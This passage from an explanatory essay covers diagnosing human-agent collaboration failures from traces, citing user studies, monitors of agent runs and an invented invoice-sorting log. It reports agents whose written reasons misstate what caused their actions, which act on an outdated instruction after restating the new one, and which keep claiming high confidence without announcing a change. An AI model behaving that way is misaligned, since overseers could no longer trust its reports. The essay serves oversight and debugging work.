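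Faults are even harder to find when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked with an agent on tasks that contained a silent defect, an obvious defect or none. They resolved 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. The researchers randomised the tasks across rounds, so practice or growing suspicion may explain the rise. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than others.

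In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at one technology company to think aloud while they worked with a coding agent for 30 minutes. The participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions mentioned, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information.

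Without guidance, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same variables it then used to predict that substitute. This circularity, known as label leakage, produces high accuracy but no evidence about who will leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had this fault in theirs, and none of them noticed. The two participants who asked the agent itself or other agents to run checks finished the whole task but did not catch the fault.

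Participants who kept more decisions for themselves tended to complete less of the task (a rank correlation of −0.59) but understand the result better (+0.73). According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Validity averaged 62% among participants with high understanding and 51% among those with low understanding. This difference wasn't significant, and the comparison was between levels of understanding, not delegation. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies, and the 30-minute limit may have made the trade-off stronger.

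In a second part of the study, without AI, participants reviewed a flawed analysis. More than half raised most of the errors visible in the text, but almost nobody raised errors that required checking a claim against its evidence. For example, nobody noticed that one passage interpreted correlations close to zero as a negative relationship. People reading a record of an agent's work may miss the same kind of error, so a legible trace should put the claim and the evidence side by side, such as the cut-off date the agent restated and the date its filter used.

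### When the written reasons are not the causes

The main objection to diagnosing a failure from a trace is that an agent's written reasons may not be what caused its actions. Sometimes the mismatch is visible in the trace, as in one TRAIL run where an agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the request on the screen. Mismatches of this kind make up the 13.2% share in MAST.

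A mismatch can also be invisible, because the stated reason fits the action but something else produced it. Researchers who planted hints in questions found that language models sometimes use a hint to reach an answer without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A plausible reason in the trace is therefore weak evidence of what caused the action, even when the agent did exactly what it wrote.

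People's accounts of their own work have a similar weakness. Before the task, 12 of Ma and colleagues' participants with less data-science expertise rated how involved they usually stay when they work with an agent. During the task, seven were less involved than they had said, and none were more involved. They were describing their usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap. The gap is still a reason to check the record of what the analyst opened, changed and approved, as well as asking the analyst.

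Several parts of a trace don't depend on the agent's reasons:

- the messages each partner sent, with times
- the tools the agent used, and the values it gave them
- the results the tools returned
- the saved versions of the goal, the plan and the files
- the analyst's approvals and overrides

This holds only if the surrounding software records these events. If the agent writes the log itself, each entry is another statement to check. Stated confidence and restatements fall between these two kinds of evidence. The analyst can compare stated confidence with results, however the agent arrived at it. A correct restatement shows that the message arrived and that the agent could reproduce the new date, but not that the agent will use it.

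Naagarajan and Streif's experiments support giving more weight to the results of an agent's work than to what the agent says. They asked a language model to judge from the transcript whether customer-service runs had failed, and its AUROC was 0.43, no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database, and successful and failed runs could end with the same polite message. A monitor that compared the agent's internal activity with that of successful runs reached 0.79. This monitor needs access to the model's internals, and it identifies unusual runs without explaining them.

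The written reasons are still useful as hypotheses. If the agent writes that it chose March because of the old instruction, the analyst can remove that instruction and rerun the batch. If the agent still chooses March, the old instruction wasn't necessary for the mistake. A few reruns are better than one, since the agent's behaviour may vary between runs.

### A diagnosis from ten lines

Suppose that the invoice job goes badly in a different way from before. At the end, the analyst finds 12 of the last 120 invoices in March instead of April, as well as many misread totals from batch 21 onwards. These are the relevant lines from the invented log:

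| Line | When | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before batch 1 | Analyst | Sets goal version 1: cut-off 31 March; agent must announce new file types |
| 2 | Before batch 1 | Agent | Restates version 1 correctly |
| 3 | Batch 21 | File check | All ten files are images |
| 4 | Batch 21 | Agent | Switches to the image-reading tool; states 95% confidence |
| 5 | Batch 21 | Analyst | Approves all ten drafts after eight seconds |
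| 6 | After batch 28 | Analyst | Sends goal version 2: cut-off 26 March |
| 7 | After batch 28 | Agent | Restates: "Invoices dated 27 March or later go in April" |
| 8 | Batch 29 | Agent | Gives its reason: "Applying the new cut-off" |
| 9 | Batch 29 | Sorting filter | Runs with 31 March as the cut-off |
| 10 | Batch 29 | Accounts file | Saves an invoice dated 28 March under March |

The easiest way to diagnose the wrong periods is to start from a wrong result and work backwards. The result in line 10 is wrong because the filter in line 9 used the old date. Lines 6 and 7 show that the analyst announced the change and the agent restated it correctly, so the agent had the right date but didn't act on it. Line 8 would mislead anyone who read only the agent's reasons.

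The analyst can test this diagnosis by restoring the files to their state before batch 29, setting the filter to 26 March and running the batch again. If the invoice moves to April, the filter setting was a decisive error as Zhang and colleagues define it. AGDebugger allows similar tests by saving the agents' state before each message.

The misread totals have a different cause. Line 4 shows that the agent changed tools when the scans began, so it had noticed the change, at least in the sense that it behaved differently. The starting agreement in line 1 required an announcement, but the log contains none. The agent also kept stating 95% confidence, which gave the analyst no reason to look more closely.

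The analyst's eight-second approval also contributed to the failure. A careful look at ten drafts might have revealed the scans even without a message from the agent. But the log isn't enough to prove what the analyst would have done if the agent had announced the scans. Software can restore an agent to an earlier state, but the analyst now knows how the job turned out, so attributing part of a failure to a person remains a matter of judgement.

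### Four causes and their remedies

A change can fail to reach the work at four points:

| Cause | What the trace shows | Invoice example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change not noticed | Signs of the change were available to a partner, whose actions stayed the same | The file check returns "image", but the agent keeps using the tool for digital files | Check for the change automatically at the start of each batch |
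| Noticed but not announced | One partner's actions changed, but they sent no message | Lines 3 to 5 | Have the software send a message whenever the file type or goal version changes |
| Announced but not understood | The receiver didn't respond, or restated the change wrongly | The agent restates the new rule as "26 March or later goes in April" | Ask for a restatement and an answer to a test case, such as an invoice dated 26 March |
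| Understood but not acted on | The restatement was right, but a later action used the old value | Lines 6 to 10 | Have the filter take its date from the current goal version, and stop the batch if the two differ |

Fixing the wrong cause can waste effort without preventing the next failure. In the ten-line log, a clearer message about the cut-off date would not have helped, because the agent had already restated the date correctly. A better file check at batch 21 would not have helped either, because the existing one worked.

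The third cause includes messages the receiver never perceives, such as the brief chirp on the Royal Majesty. If the trace contains no acknowledgement, the analyst should first check whether the message arrived, because rewording a message that never arrived won't help.

The same causes apply to the analyst, who may not have noticed a change because they didn't read the finance manager's email, or may have read it without announcing the change to the agent. If the analyst acknowledges the scans and still leaves them to the agent, the fourth cause is possible, but the deadline may also have left no time for manual work. The analyst should therefore record the reason for the decision in the trace at the time, because it is easy to remember a better reason after a failure.

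The pair can then test the remedy on the failure that prompted it. They restore batch 29, leave 31 March in the filter on purpose and start the run. If the new check works, the batch stops before the agent saves any drafts.
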